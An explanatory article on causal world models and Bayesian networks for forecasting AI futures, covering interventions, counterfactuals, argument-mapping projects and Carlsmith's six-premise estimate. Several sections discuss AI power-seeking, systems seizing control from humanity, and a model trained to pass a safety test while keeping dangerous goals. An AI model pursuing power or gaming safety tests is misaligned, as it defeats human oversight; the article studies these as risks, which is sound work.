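# Causal world models for representing and simulating future AI scenarios

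## What a causal world model is, and what it can answer

A causal world model is a set of variables with stated cause-and-effect links between them, from which people can derive different futures. In a model about artificial intelligence, the variables might be the computing power available for training, the laws in force, or the number of serious accidents. The links describe how a change in one variable would alter the chances of another. A scenario is one course of events, or one combination of outcomes, that the model allows. Forecasters and risk analysts build these models because many AI policy questions are about effects. For example, a legislator may want to know whether a law would reduce accidents, and knowing that laws and accidents tend to occur together does little to answer that.

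AI researchers also use the term "world model" to mean a simulator that an AI agent learns from experience, usually a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe next if it takes a given action. A robot can use one to try out a grasp before it moves its arm. A causal world model in the forecasters' sense is a description of society that people write, argue over and revise, and it need not involve machine learning.

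### Variables, arrows and probabilities

A variable is anything that can take one of several values, such as a price or whether an event happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level depends on the supply and the knob, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether the meat is on the grill. A causal graph shows these relationships with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The nodes with arrows into a variable are its parents. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes, since adding an intermediate step can make a direct cause indirect. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, namely that one variable has no direct effect on the other.

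In the grill example, the settings determine the result. Nobody has equations of that kind for politics, so many models of AI's future use probabilities instead. A Bayesian network is a graph without loops in which each variable has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. To calculate the probability of a scenario, the modeller takes the entries that match it, one from each table, and multiplies them. This calculation assumes the Markov condition, which is that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything that is not its effect. For example, if accidents influence legislation only by alarming the public, someone who already knows how alarmed the public is learns nothing more about legislation from hearing of an accident.

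### Licensing and harm: an invented example

The difference between learning that something is true and making it true is easiest to see in a numerical example. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates.

Let W be a serious AI incident by 2028, with probability 0.3. Let R be strict licensing of frontier training, which requires a company to get a permit before it trains the most capable models. Governments decide on R after they know whether W has happened, and adopt it with probability 0.6 if it has and 0.1 if it hasn't. Let H be large-scale harm from AI by 2032. Arrows run from W to R, from W to H, and from R to H.

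| Incident (W) | Licensing (R) | Probability of the combination | Probability of harm, given the combination | Probability of the combination with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.0360 |
| yes | no | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.0480 |
| no | yes | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.0035 |
| no | no | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.0630 |

The last column adds up to 0.1505, so the overall forecast of harm is about 15%.

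Suppose someone learns only that licensing is in force. Licensing has a total probability of 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25, and 0.18 of that comes with an incident, so learning this raises the probability of an incident from 30% to 72%. The probability of harm becomes (0.036 + 0.0035) / 0.25, or 15.8%. If they had instead learned that there was no licensing, it would have been (0.048 + 0.063) / 0.75, or 14.8%. These are conditional forecasts, which are probabilities of one event given that another is observed, and they make licensing appear to slightly increase the risk of harm.

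Imposing licensing is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside regardless of its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(R). In the graph, the intervention deletes the arrow from W to R. Licensing imposed regardless of events is not evidence about them, so the probability of an incident stays at 30%. The probability of harm is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 9.5%. Blocking licensing in all circumstances gives 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 19%, so imposing licensing halves the probability of harm compared with blocking it.

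Both calculations use the same harm table. They differ only in how they weight the two cases, incident and no incident:

P(H | R) = Σ P(w | R) × P(H | R, w)

P(H | do(R)) = Σ P(w) × P(H | R, w)

where the sum runs over the two values w of W. The first line weights the cases 72 to 28 and the second 30 to 70. Licensing halves the risk after an incident (from 0.4 to 0.2) and also without one (from 0.1 to 0.05), and yet harm is more common where licensing exists, because incidents bring about both. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

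The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder example. On some days Cheryl has an undetectable potassium deficiency, which causes her both to eat bananas and to get migraines. Her chance of a migraine is about 65% when she happens to eat a banana and 12% when she doesn't. If an intervention determines whether she eats one, the chance is 26% either way, because bananas don't affect her migraines. In the invented licensing example, licensing does help, but it is correlated with worse outcomes.

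The 9.5% figure depends on the graph's arrows as well as its probabilities. Someone could reverse the arrow between W and R, so that licensing causes incidents, and choose new probabilities that reproduce every figure in the table above. In that model, the probability of harm after imposing licensing would be 15.8%. Passive observation of these three variables could never distinguish the two graphs, but the order of events does, because the incident comes first. A hidden common cause is harder to rule out. Suppose international tension makes governments less willing to license and also makes harm more likely. Weighting by W alone would then give the wrong answer. Pearl's back-door criterion states when weighting by a set of variables is enough: none of them may be an effect of R, and together they must block every path between R and harm that has an arrow pointing into R. Nobody can randomise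 national licensing regimes to check that no such path remains open, so for AI policy that claim is largely a matter of judgement.

### Looking back: counterfactuals

Suppose that by 2032 an incident has occurred, licensing has not been introduced, and there has been large-scale harm. Whether licensing would have prevented the harm is a counterfactual question, one about what would have happened had things gone differently. *Causal Inference in Educational Systems* (2021) describes Pearl's ordering of causal questions as a ladder with three rungs: seeing ("What is?"), doing ("What if?") and imagining ("Why?"). Counterfactuals are the last rung. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that questions about interventions typically concern the future, while counterfactual questions concern events that have already occurred.

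The tables above cannot settle the question about 2032. Suppose there are 100 worlds with an incident and no licensing, and 40 of them end in harm. With licensing, 20 of the same 100 would. If those 20 are all among the original 40, licensing would have prevented harm in half of the 40, and the answer is 50%. But the 20 might all be among the other 60, perhaps because licensing there would have driven development towards careless companies abroad. Licensing would then have prevented harm in all of the original 40 while causing it in 20 others, and the answer is 100%. The tables are consistent with both cases and everything between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar range, 45% to 100%, for the probability that a man exposed to asbestos would have escaped lung cancer without the exposure.

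Narrowing the range takes a full set of structural equations, one per variable, of the form

X = f(parents of X, U)

where U stands for every influence that the modeller has left out. The procedure then has three steps. The analyst first uses what actually happened to update the probabilities of the U terms, next replaces the equation for the variable in question with its imagined value, and finally works out the consequences. The order matters: the observations come from the actual world, in which nobody intervened. For a forecast of AI policy the loss is bearable, since intervention questions need only the graph and the tables. It matters more after a disaster, when people want to know who or what was to blame.

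### Stories, forecasts and trend lines

A story about the future follows one path, while the three yes-or-no variables in the invented example allow eight. The most likely path (no incident, no licensing, no harm) has a probability of about 57%. A dramatic one, in which an incident leads to licensing but harm still occurs, has a probability of 3.6%. A writer can make either path convincing and add details that the variables leave out, such as who acts, in what order and with what motives. But a reader can't learn from a single story how probable the other paths are.

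A single forecast, such as "15% by 2032", covers all the paths at once. Its great strength is that events can eventually count for or against it. But it has no parts to alter, so it can't be used to work out what licensing would do.

A trend line holds only as long as whatever produced the trend continues. In the 1950s, managers at General Electric were puzzled by a three-year cycle in employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), simulated the firm's hiring and layoff rules by hand. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, he showed that the firm's internal structure, not the wider business cycle, produced the swings. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* describes the mechanism as overshoot, in which managers reacted too late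 or too strongly to changes in sales or inventory. The managers could learn from this what they could change, which they could not have learned by extending the cycle on graph paper.

### Where the methods came from

Causal modelling goes back to the work of the biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s, but Forrester's hand calculations began the branch that simulates whole social systems. He named it system dynamics and set it out in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). Its central idea is the feedback loop, a chain of causes that returns to its starting point. In 1970, flying home from a meeting of the Club of Rome, a group concerned with global problems, he sketched a model of the world's economy and ecosystem. His former student Dennis Meadows led the larger study behind the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which linked population, agricultural and industrial production,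 natural resources and pollution. Two of its scenarios ended in collapse and a third in a stable world. According to Wikipedia's *The Limits to Growth*, the team called its projections predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word". They were meant to show how the system tends to behave.

Cross-impact analysis starts from separate events rather than the flows Forrester used. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised it in 1966 and first turned it into a card game, *Future*, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotion. As Gordon recounts in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), each card carried a possible event and its probability, and a roll of a twenty-sided die decided whether the event occurred. If it did, players turned the card over and adjusted the probabilities of other events as the back instructed. Players could also "invest" in an event to make it more likely, which represented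 policy. In 1968 Gordon and a colleague programmed the procedure at the University of California, Los Angeles, and ran it many times, counting how often each event occurred. This was an early Monte Carlo simulation of the future, meaning a model run repeatedly with chance deciding the uncertain inputs.

Ambiguous wording weakened the method. Gordon's experts typically answered the question "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?", which can be read as asking about evidence or about effects. In the licensing example, an expert who held the invented beliefs above and read it as a question about evidence would enter 15.8% for harm given licensing. A player who then invested in licensing would see the risk rise. If the expert read it as a question about effects, they would enter 9.5%, and the player would see the risk fall.

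Pearl formalised Bayesian networks as a language for reasoning with probabilities. He later added the do-calculus, a set of rules for working out the effect of an intervention from a causal graph, even when some variables are unobserved. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) counts this work among five research traditions that feed into current models of AI risk. It also notes that a standard Bayesian network has no loops, so it cannot directly represent feedback, such as AI speeding up AI research. Modellers who care most about that feedback still tend to use equations that describe change over time, as Forrester did.

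*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) is an early application of causal modeling to AI's future. It covers routes by which AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves might seize control from humanity. The model combines fault trees, which trace a disaster back to the combinations of events that could produce it, with influence diagrams, which are graphs that can include decisions. It also marks places where an intervention could block these routes. Other groups have since made causal maps of wider arguments about AI.

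### Three jobs

People use these models to forecast, locate disagreements and compare policies. Forecasting means adding up the probabilities of the scenarios in which an event occurs and revising the total as news comes in, as the traveller did on hearing about licensing. For Jackson and colleagues, the news could be a test of an AI system's capabilities or a reported incident. They stress that a capability test alone does not measure risk, because harm also depends on who uses the system and how well its targets defend themselves. A causal model is a way to connect test results to risk.

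Two forecasters can give the same probability of harm while disagreeing about what causes it. Imagine a second forecaster who accepts the invented figures for incidents and licensing but thinks licensing has no effect on harm. She puts the probability of harm at 0.27 after an incident and 0.1 otherwise, so her total is 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.1, again about 15%. The two would seem to agree until someone proposed a licensing law. A crux is a claim whose truth or falsity would substantially change a person's view of the main question. Their crux is whether licensing reduces harm, and evidence about how often incidents happen would not bring them closer. Jackson and colleagues think building a model is useful even before anyone fills in the numbers, because it forces people to state their assumptions.

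A policy's effect should be measured against the risk without any new policy. In the first forecaster's model, that risk is 15%, and it already includes a 25% chance that governments adopt licensing on their own. Guaranteeing licensing lowers the risk to 9.5%, and blocking it raises the risk to 19%. A campaign that made licensing certain would therefore remove about 5.5 percentage points of risk, not the 9.5 points between guaranteeing and blocking it. Preventing all serious incidents up to 2028 would also bring the risk down to 9.5%, a coincidence of the invented numbers, and doing both would bring it to 5%. Choosing between the two policies would require knowing what each costs, and this model has no variable for cost.

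## Turning arguments about AI into causal maps

Most arguments about AI's future are long essays that mix claims about technology, economics and politics. Readers tend to treat each essay as a separate story, so it is hard to see where two essays disagree. They may predict opposite outcomes because of one assumption several steps earlier in the argument. Or, like the two forecasters in the licensing example, they may agree on the outcome and disagree about its causes. Mapping the claims and the links between them makes these differences easier to find.

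Three projects have drawn causal maps of arguments about AI. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) drew one by hand in 2021 and 2022. AMTAIR, the subject of a 2025 master's thesis, uses language models for most of the work. Causal Power began in 2026 at the Compact Institute, a policy organisation. The institute draws its maps in Radiant, a tool that the forecasting platform Metaculus built to show how forecasts relate to one another.

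### Splitting the text into claims

The first step is to split the text into claims that people can dispute one at a time, which Compact calls atomic claims. A claim is atomic if a reader could give it a single confidence estimate without having to accept another proposition. It should refer to a specific actor or system and describe one state, comparison or change. If a reader could accept one part of a claim and reject another, the mapper splits it again.

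"Humans remain in the loop", a common reassurance about automated decisions, fails this test. Compact breaks it into five claims:

- a human has a position in the chain of decision
- that human receives enough information to evaluate the decision
- the human has time to act before the decision takes effect
- the human has the authority to refuse
- a refusal makes a difference to what happens

An officer with three seconds to veto a drone strike has a role in the decision and the authority to refuse, but probably not enough time. A law could grant that authority, but she would have enough time only if the system were slower. A causal map that combines role, authority and time in one node can't show that authority and time depend on different things.

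The next step is to word each claim so that events can show whether it is true. Compact turns "AI can replace most human workers" into a question with a date and a threshold: before 2030, will an AI system complete, without help, more than 80% of a named set of tasks that take human experts over a week? Forecasters can answer this question, but it is narrower than the original claim. A system could meet the threshold while employers kept their staff because of cost, liability or habit. A careful mapper would keep replacement as a separate node and draw an arrow to it from the capability.

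Splitting could go on indefinitely, so mappers also have to choose a level of detail. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* presents a later MTAIR model. Participants in a workshop on that model thought "advanced capabilities" was too vague and suggested more measurable skills, such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda. They also saw a reason to treat an AI system's awareness of its strategic situation separately from its ability to plan, since a single node for both would hide the possibility that awareness comes first. In that case, early attempts at manipulation might be clumsy enough for people to notice, and the warning could lower the total risk.

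But adding nodes means specifying more probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs eight conditional probabilities, and one with five needs 32. Compact handles this by working at two levels. For AI-enabled coups, it has drawn a broad map, in which a handful of nodes cover matters such as military procurement and the loyalty of AI models, and a more detailed map of one of the dynamics involved. It suggests using disputability to decide when to stop splitting nodes, but hasn't yet worked out that rule in detail.

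### What an arrow means

After identifying the claims, the mapper links them. The word "because" can introduce a cause, a piece of evidence or a premise, and only a cause should get an arrow to the claim it explains in a causal graph. In "the road closed because the river flooded", the flood is a cause. In "the river must have flooded, because the road is closed", the closure is evidence of the flood. In "an advanced AI would probably seek resources, because resources help with almost any goal", the second half is a premise that supports the argument.

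An invented example shows what goes wrong when a map mixes them. Suppose a new AI model has a 20% chance of having dangerous goals. If it has them, there is a 50% chance it will cause serious harm. If it doesn't, it will cause none, so the overall probability of harm is 10%. Dangerous models fail a safety test 80% of the time, and safe ones 10%. If the model passes, the probability that it has dangerous goals falls to 0.04 / 0.76, or about 5%, and the probability of harm falls to about 2.6%.

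Someone mapping the reasoning might draw arrows from the test result to the goals and from the goals to the harm, following the order in which an analyst thinks. This map works for forecasting, but not for predicting what happens if the company trains the model to pass this particular test and the training changes nothing else. An analyst who reads the arrows as causes would set the result to "pass" and report that the probability of harm has fallen to 2.6%. In the causal graph, the arrow runs from the goals to the result, so fixing the result leaves the probability of harm at 10%, and the company can no longer use the test as a warning.

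Some premises are general principles, such as the usefulness of resources. A principle like this does not occur at a particular time and nobody can change it, so it makes no sense to ask what would happen if someone intervened on it. It is better to record it as a note on the causal arrow it justifies. Arrows that show support also encourage people to count arguments. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* warns against this because different arguments for the same position almost always share some assumptions.

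Many premises can be converted directly into causes in a causal map. For example, "Institutions are mobilising to address the risk" is an objection to the claim that AI is dangerous, and it also describes something that could prevent harm. "Experts who study the subject are worried" can't be converted this way. It may be good evidence of danger, but calming the experts would not make AI any safer.

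### MTAIR: a map of the whole debate

In 2019, the AI safety researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah diagrammed the main hypotheses in debates about AI risk and how they were related, to show some of the cruxes visually (*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, 2022). The MTAIR team set out to add more hypotheses and newer research, and then to turn the informal diagram into a quantitative model. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory funded the first year, and several team members outside the laboratory volunteered. David Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021) collects the eight posts in which the team presented a preliminary version and asked for criticism.

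The map centres on high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across a wide range of tasks. It consists of modules, each containing its own diagram. The modules on hardware, neuroscience, progress in AI methods and competition between developers cover what might lead to such AI. Another module covers analogies, such as the comparison with human evolution. These feed into modules on the possible paths to high-level machine intelligence, how suddenly its abilities might grow, and whether a trained system might develop goals of its own. Further modules cover research programmes that might make AI safer. The map ends with two kinds of failure. Either an AI system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and causes a catastrophe, or humanity gradually loses control.

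The map connects separate debates. For example, researchers disagree about whether high-level AI would act as an agent with aims, which affects whether it would try to modify itself or design a successor. They also disagree about whether it could succeed, which affects how plausible very fast growth in abilities is and, in turn, the probability of catastrophe. A person who rejects the first step can see how much of the rest she doesn't need to argue about.

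The team used Analytica, commercial software in which a user can open a node to see its definition or the diagram inside it. People without an expensive licence could view the full map but not edit it, which was awkward because the team wanted critics to change it. The later MTAIR model runs in a web browser, where visitors can enter their own estimates with sliders.

In the MTAIR map, an arrow from one node to another means that information about the first changes the probability of the second. The team was explicit that the map is not a causal model as such. Some arrows are also causal, but many are not. In the analogies module, for example, how quickly human intelligence evolved may be evidence about how quickly machine intelligence could grow, but it does not cause that growth. The map is therefore suited to organising a debate or making a forecast. Before using it to compare policies,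 an analyst would have to decide which of the relevant arrows would still hold after an intervention.

The team planned to have experts supply probabilities and then use a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate when advanced AI might arrive, how probable each catastrophe was and whether a given safety strategy would prevent it. When it published the last post of the 2021 series, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team had tried its elicitation methods internally but still had not tried them on outside experts. It had designed an exercise in which experts sort cards bearing technical terms into groups and explain their choices, because estimates of when high-level AI will arrive are of little use if each expert means something different by "high-level AI". The team also raised the possibility that the map might prove more valuable than any numbers.

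The 2022 report describes software that can take in probability estimates, but it does not provide a finished set of them. The project later quantified a much narrower model, in *A model based approach to AI existential risk*. That model has about 150 objects and covers one argument, Joseph Carlsmith's six-step case that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe, along with some general considerations that might make people trust the argument more or less.

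### AMTAIR: extraction by language model

Valentin Meyer, a master's student at the University of Bayreuth, estimated, partly from the MTAIR team's reports, that formalising one argument by hand takes 200 to 400 hours of expert time. His *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025) presents AMTAIR, a program that produces a Bayesian network from a text in minutes.

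The thesis's design chapter, *AMTAIR*, sets out the steps. The program cleans up the document and picks out the passages that contain arguments. A language model, GPT-4 or Claude, looks for wording such as "leads to" or "results in" and writes the claims as an indented list, with causes beneath their effects. People can inspect and correct this list before any probabilities are added. The program then generates a question for each probability the network needs, and the language model answers from the text where it can. Finally, the program checks that the graph has no loops, builds the network and displays it on a page where users can click on a node to see its table.

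The indented list uses ArgDown, a notation for arguments in which indentation normally shows that one claim supports another. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, an earlier chapter, Meyer explains that he uses indentation to show causal influence instead. This makes it easy to mistake a reason for a cause. For example, one of the phrases the language model looks for is "depends on", which marks a cause in "harm depends on deployment" but an assumption in "this conclusion depends on rapid progress". The language model has to distinguish these uses.

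In Meyer's simplest test text, rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, and people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains. AMTAIR identified the right three variables and three arrows, but it also turned "usually don't" into a 1% chance of the sprinkler running in the rain, which is far more definite than the wording. For Carlsmith's report, AMTAIR generated more than 100 probability questions. The language model used Carlsmith's estimates where he gave them and inferred the rest, so the resulting network only partly represents his view.

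The published excerpt from that network is also inconsistent. It gives human disempowerment a probability of 0.208, and catastrophe a probability of 0.95 if disempowerment happens and zero if it doesn't. The overall probability of catastrophe should therefore be about 20%, but the excerpt lists 5%. Meyer writes that the format would let a future version detect inconsistencies like this.

Nobody has measured how accurate AMTAIR is. Meyer says the program could be useful at 70–80% accuracy on structure, but he does not report this as a result. He had two people, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, independently map Carlsmith's report and a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI might add to existential risk. For Carlsmith's report, he says AMTAIR found the same main chain as they did and its probabilities fell within the range of human readings, but he gives no scores.

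The two people who mapped the Bucknall paper agreed closely on the main variables and links, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points, for example on how likely nuclear conflict is if AI has compromised political decision-making. The paper contains few numbers, and a phrase such as "may intensify cyber warfare" could reasonably mean anything from 40% to 70%. This is evidence that careful readers can recover the structure of an argument more reliably than its probabilities. It is little evidence about AMTAIR, since it compares two people with each other. It also isn't clear that AMTAIR processed the paper. The design chapter reports a run of under two minutes, compared with four to six hours for each person, but an appendix, *Bucknall Case Study*, gives under two minutes as the expected time.

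The appendix also shows how easily non-causal links can get into a causal map. The two readers weren't sure whether AI that helps a regime monitor its citizens causes stable repression or is part of what the term means. The map's node for near-term AI is described as "near term AI can act as intermediate risk factor", which is the paper's thesis rather than an event in the world. An arrow runs into this node from an AI arms race between states, which would mean that the arms race makes the thesis true. An analyst studying the effect of an arms-control treaty would do better to remove the node and link the arms race directly to the dangers it might increase.

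### Marking the cruxes

When two essays are mapped using the same terms, readers can look for the claim where they diverge. For example, "AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption lags well behind invention, while "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people lose influence over their institutions step by step because competition pushes states to adopt AI quickly. Compact has proposed that the two diverge at the claim "Defensive AI becomes stronger than offensive AI over time."

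By Compact's own rule, this claim needs further splitting, because a reader could accept it for computer security and reject it for biological weapons. It is also an odd place for the two views to divide, since Compact describes them as differing over the speed of adoption. Adoption speed could affect defence, for instance if slow adoption leaves hospitals and power companies without the protection AI could give them, but the map would have to show that link. People could also lose influence without any successful attack, for instance if a government hands decisions to AI to keep up with its rivals. Compact lists as an open question how far disempowerment would go if defences kept pace with AI's capabilities. For now, its proposed crux is better treated as a hypothesis.

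Someone could check this by asking people on each side how much their forecasts would change if the claim turned out to be true, and how much if it turned out to be false. Forecasters can similarly score questions by their value of information, which is how much learning the answer is expected to change a forecast.

Some cruxes lie within a single essay. "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research, has one ending in which development slows and another in which the race continues. On Compact's map, whether the United States and China reach a deal determines whether there are limits on training the most capable models. A mapper who copied only one ending would lose that branch. Policies also have cruxes. A proposal for the government to take over AI companies depends on the most capable systems being in few enough hands for control to be transferred. It would fail if open copies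 were everywhere, whatever its other merits.

### Does a tidy map claim too much?

A finished map looks authoritative because every link is drawn the same way, whether it rests on decades of data or on one paragraph of speculation. Compact acknowledges that a clean set of causal pathways can suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. It says its maps are likely to leave out some links and draw others at the wrong level of abstraction, and it presents them as working models for others to contest. The MTAIR team likewise said its model was already wrong in places and asked readers to point out where.

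In the chapter *Discussion*, Meyer replies that the realistic alternative to an imperfect map is usually no map at all. Like Jackson and colleagues, he thinks it is useful to make people state their assumptions. He adds that when the program has trouble distinguishing a claim that supports another from one that merely relates to it, the original text is often ambiguous. He admits that the program can also miss a connection that a person would infer. Given a sentence about economic incentives undermining technical safety work, it might record the incentives and the safety work as separate claims with no link between them.

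This is a good argument for drawing the map but a weaker one for the finished map, because readers can more easily dispute an arrow they see than notice one that is missing. The later MTAIR model helps with this by using hatched nodes and dashed arrows to show considerations that should affect the user's judgement but are left out of the calculation. Readers can therefore see at least some of the omissions.

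Some evidence suggests that an explicit model can help opponents agree. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After analysts introduced a model that focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. The account comes from people who favour the method, and the dispute was about structures that already existed. In debates about AI risk, as the same paper notes, one expert may put the risk at 15% and another at 80%, and no one can inspect the systems they are arguing about.

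Whether a map is open to dispute in practice depends on who can change it and whether they do. Compact plans to build four or five models with feedback from the original essayists, who could at least say which arrows they meant as causes. It also plans to hold workshops with forecasters and subject experts.

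## Putting probabilities on the map: event chains and Bayesian networks

The simplest way to put probabilities on a causal map is to pick one path through it and estimate the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of the whole path. A Bayesian network needs more estimates, but it can cover many paths at once and be updated with evidence about any part of the map.

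### Carlsmith's six premises

The six-step argument that MTAIR and AMTAIR both modelled is a chain of this kind. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set it out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and their plans take account of what gaining power would achieve. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each premise would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier premises were true.

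| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
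| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

The table also suggests a source for the inconsistency in AMTAIR's excerpt. The excerpt gave human disempowerment a probability of 0.208, which is the running product after premise 3. But disempowerment is premise 5, and the running product there is 5.4%, which fits the excerpt's 5% for catastrophe.

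In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying which premises he had reconsidered. Raising only premise 3 from 40% to 60% and premise 5 from 40% to 55% would bring the product to 10.6%.

### The multiple-stage objection

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that chains like this one tend to produce probabilities that are too low, and he advises against using them at all. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* defines the alleged fallacy as listing stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, multiplying them, and arriving at a low probability.

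His example is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each of the last two. By late March Trump had passed the first four, so Silver's figures gave him at most a 25% chance of passing the rest. The same article notes that prediction markets gave him 75%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and Silver's figures for the last two stages did not seem to allow for that. Yudkowsky puts this error first in a passage that Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). People multiply probabilities as they see them today, when each one should assume that every earlier stage has already happened.

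In Carlsmith's chain, someone estimating premise 5 has to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Safeguards have failed badly in that world, which makes a complete loss of control more likely than it seems now. But the damage is also a warning that governments might act on. A forecaster who pictures today's world will miss both effects, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

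The number of stages also affects the result, because people are often reluctant to give any claim a probability close to 100%. If someone never goes above 90%, a chain of six stages can have a probability of at most 53%. Splitting each stage in two lowers that maximum to 28%, even though the chain still describes the same events.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, so Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound. For example, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2, or a system that lacks one of his three properties might still seek power. Carlsmith's chain lists what must happen for a catastrophe to occur. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland suspects that this framing biases readers towards low estimates. He would rather ask what must happen for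 the world to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

The defenders have reasonable answers. When Yudkowsky criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work, Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier stages. Carlsmith points out that a forecaster who states only a final number may not notice how many things have to go wrong together. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and in terms of things going well, to check whether the framing affected the result.

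The disagreement was sharpest in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Carlsmith's forum post announcing the report. Rob Bensinger objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen, which he thought was far too high. He argued that if the catastrophe is coming, careful study shouldn't end with 94% confidence that it isn't. Carlsmith replied that his plausible range ran from 0.1% to 40%. He also doubted that routes outside his premises made up more than about half of the risk. At half, they would double his estimate, whereas the draft had suggested adding only a percentage point or two.

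Another commenter in the thread said that good forecasters often split questions into stages, because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that arguments built from many alternative routes can mislead in the opposite direction from staged ones, by making an outcome look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the true chance for each is 3%, the combined chance is 26%.

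Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, so the objection must be about the probabilities used or the routes to the outcome that the chain leaves out. The objection is a good reason to distrust a low product, but it doesn't establish how much higher the product should be.

### From one path to many

Carlsmith's six premises can be treated as yes-or-no variables, each of which may depend on all the earlier ones. Filling in every table would take 63 probabilities (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32), of which Carlsmith supplies six. The other 57 cover cases where at least one premise has already failed, which include the missing routes.

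A simplified version shows what difference they could make. The shares of worlds below and the 24.7% (the product of the probabilities of his last three premises) follow from Carlsmith's numbers. The 5% and the 3% are invented, and the zero is a simplification.

| Situation | Share of worlds | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The systems can't be built | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| They can be built, but incentives are weak | 13% | 5% | 0.65% |
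| Incentives are strong, but safe systems are not much harder to build | 31.2% | 3% | 0.94% |
| Premises 1 to 3 all hold | 20.8% | 24.7% | 5.14% |

The total is 6.7%. Small risks in the worlds that the chain leaves out add about 1.5 percentage points, because together those worlds are more likely than the one it covers.

The only way to add evidence to an event chain is to raise a premise's probability to 100% when it turns out to be true. If premises 1 and 2 came true, Carlsmith's 5.1% would rise to 9.9%. In a Bayesian network, we can set any variable to its observed value and recalculate the probabilities of the rest, including that variable's causes. In the licensing example, the chance of a serious incident was 30%. If we learn only that harm occurred, that chance rises to 56%, because worlds with an incident account for 0.036 + 0.048 = 0.084 of the 0.1505 total probability of harm. Risk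 analysts call this inference from effects to causes diagnostic reasoning.

### Why the tables grow

Each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the size of a variable's table, so a variable with eight such causes needs 256 probabilities. An expert who spent two minutes on each would need more than eight hours for that one variable, and many of the questions would be about combinations she had never considered, such as the second, third and seventh causes being present and the others absent.

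A common shortcut is the noisy-OR rule. The expert gives each cause a single number, the probability that it would produce the effect by itself. With eight causes that makes eight numbers, plus one for the chance that something not on the list produces the effect, which modellers call the leak. The effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it and the leak does too:

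P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × Π (1 − pᵢ)

where the product covers the causes that are present.

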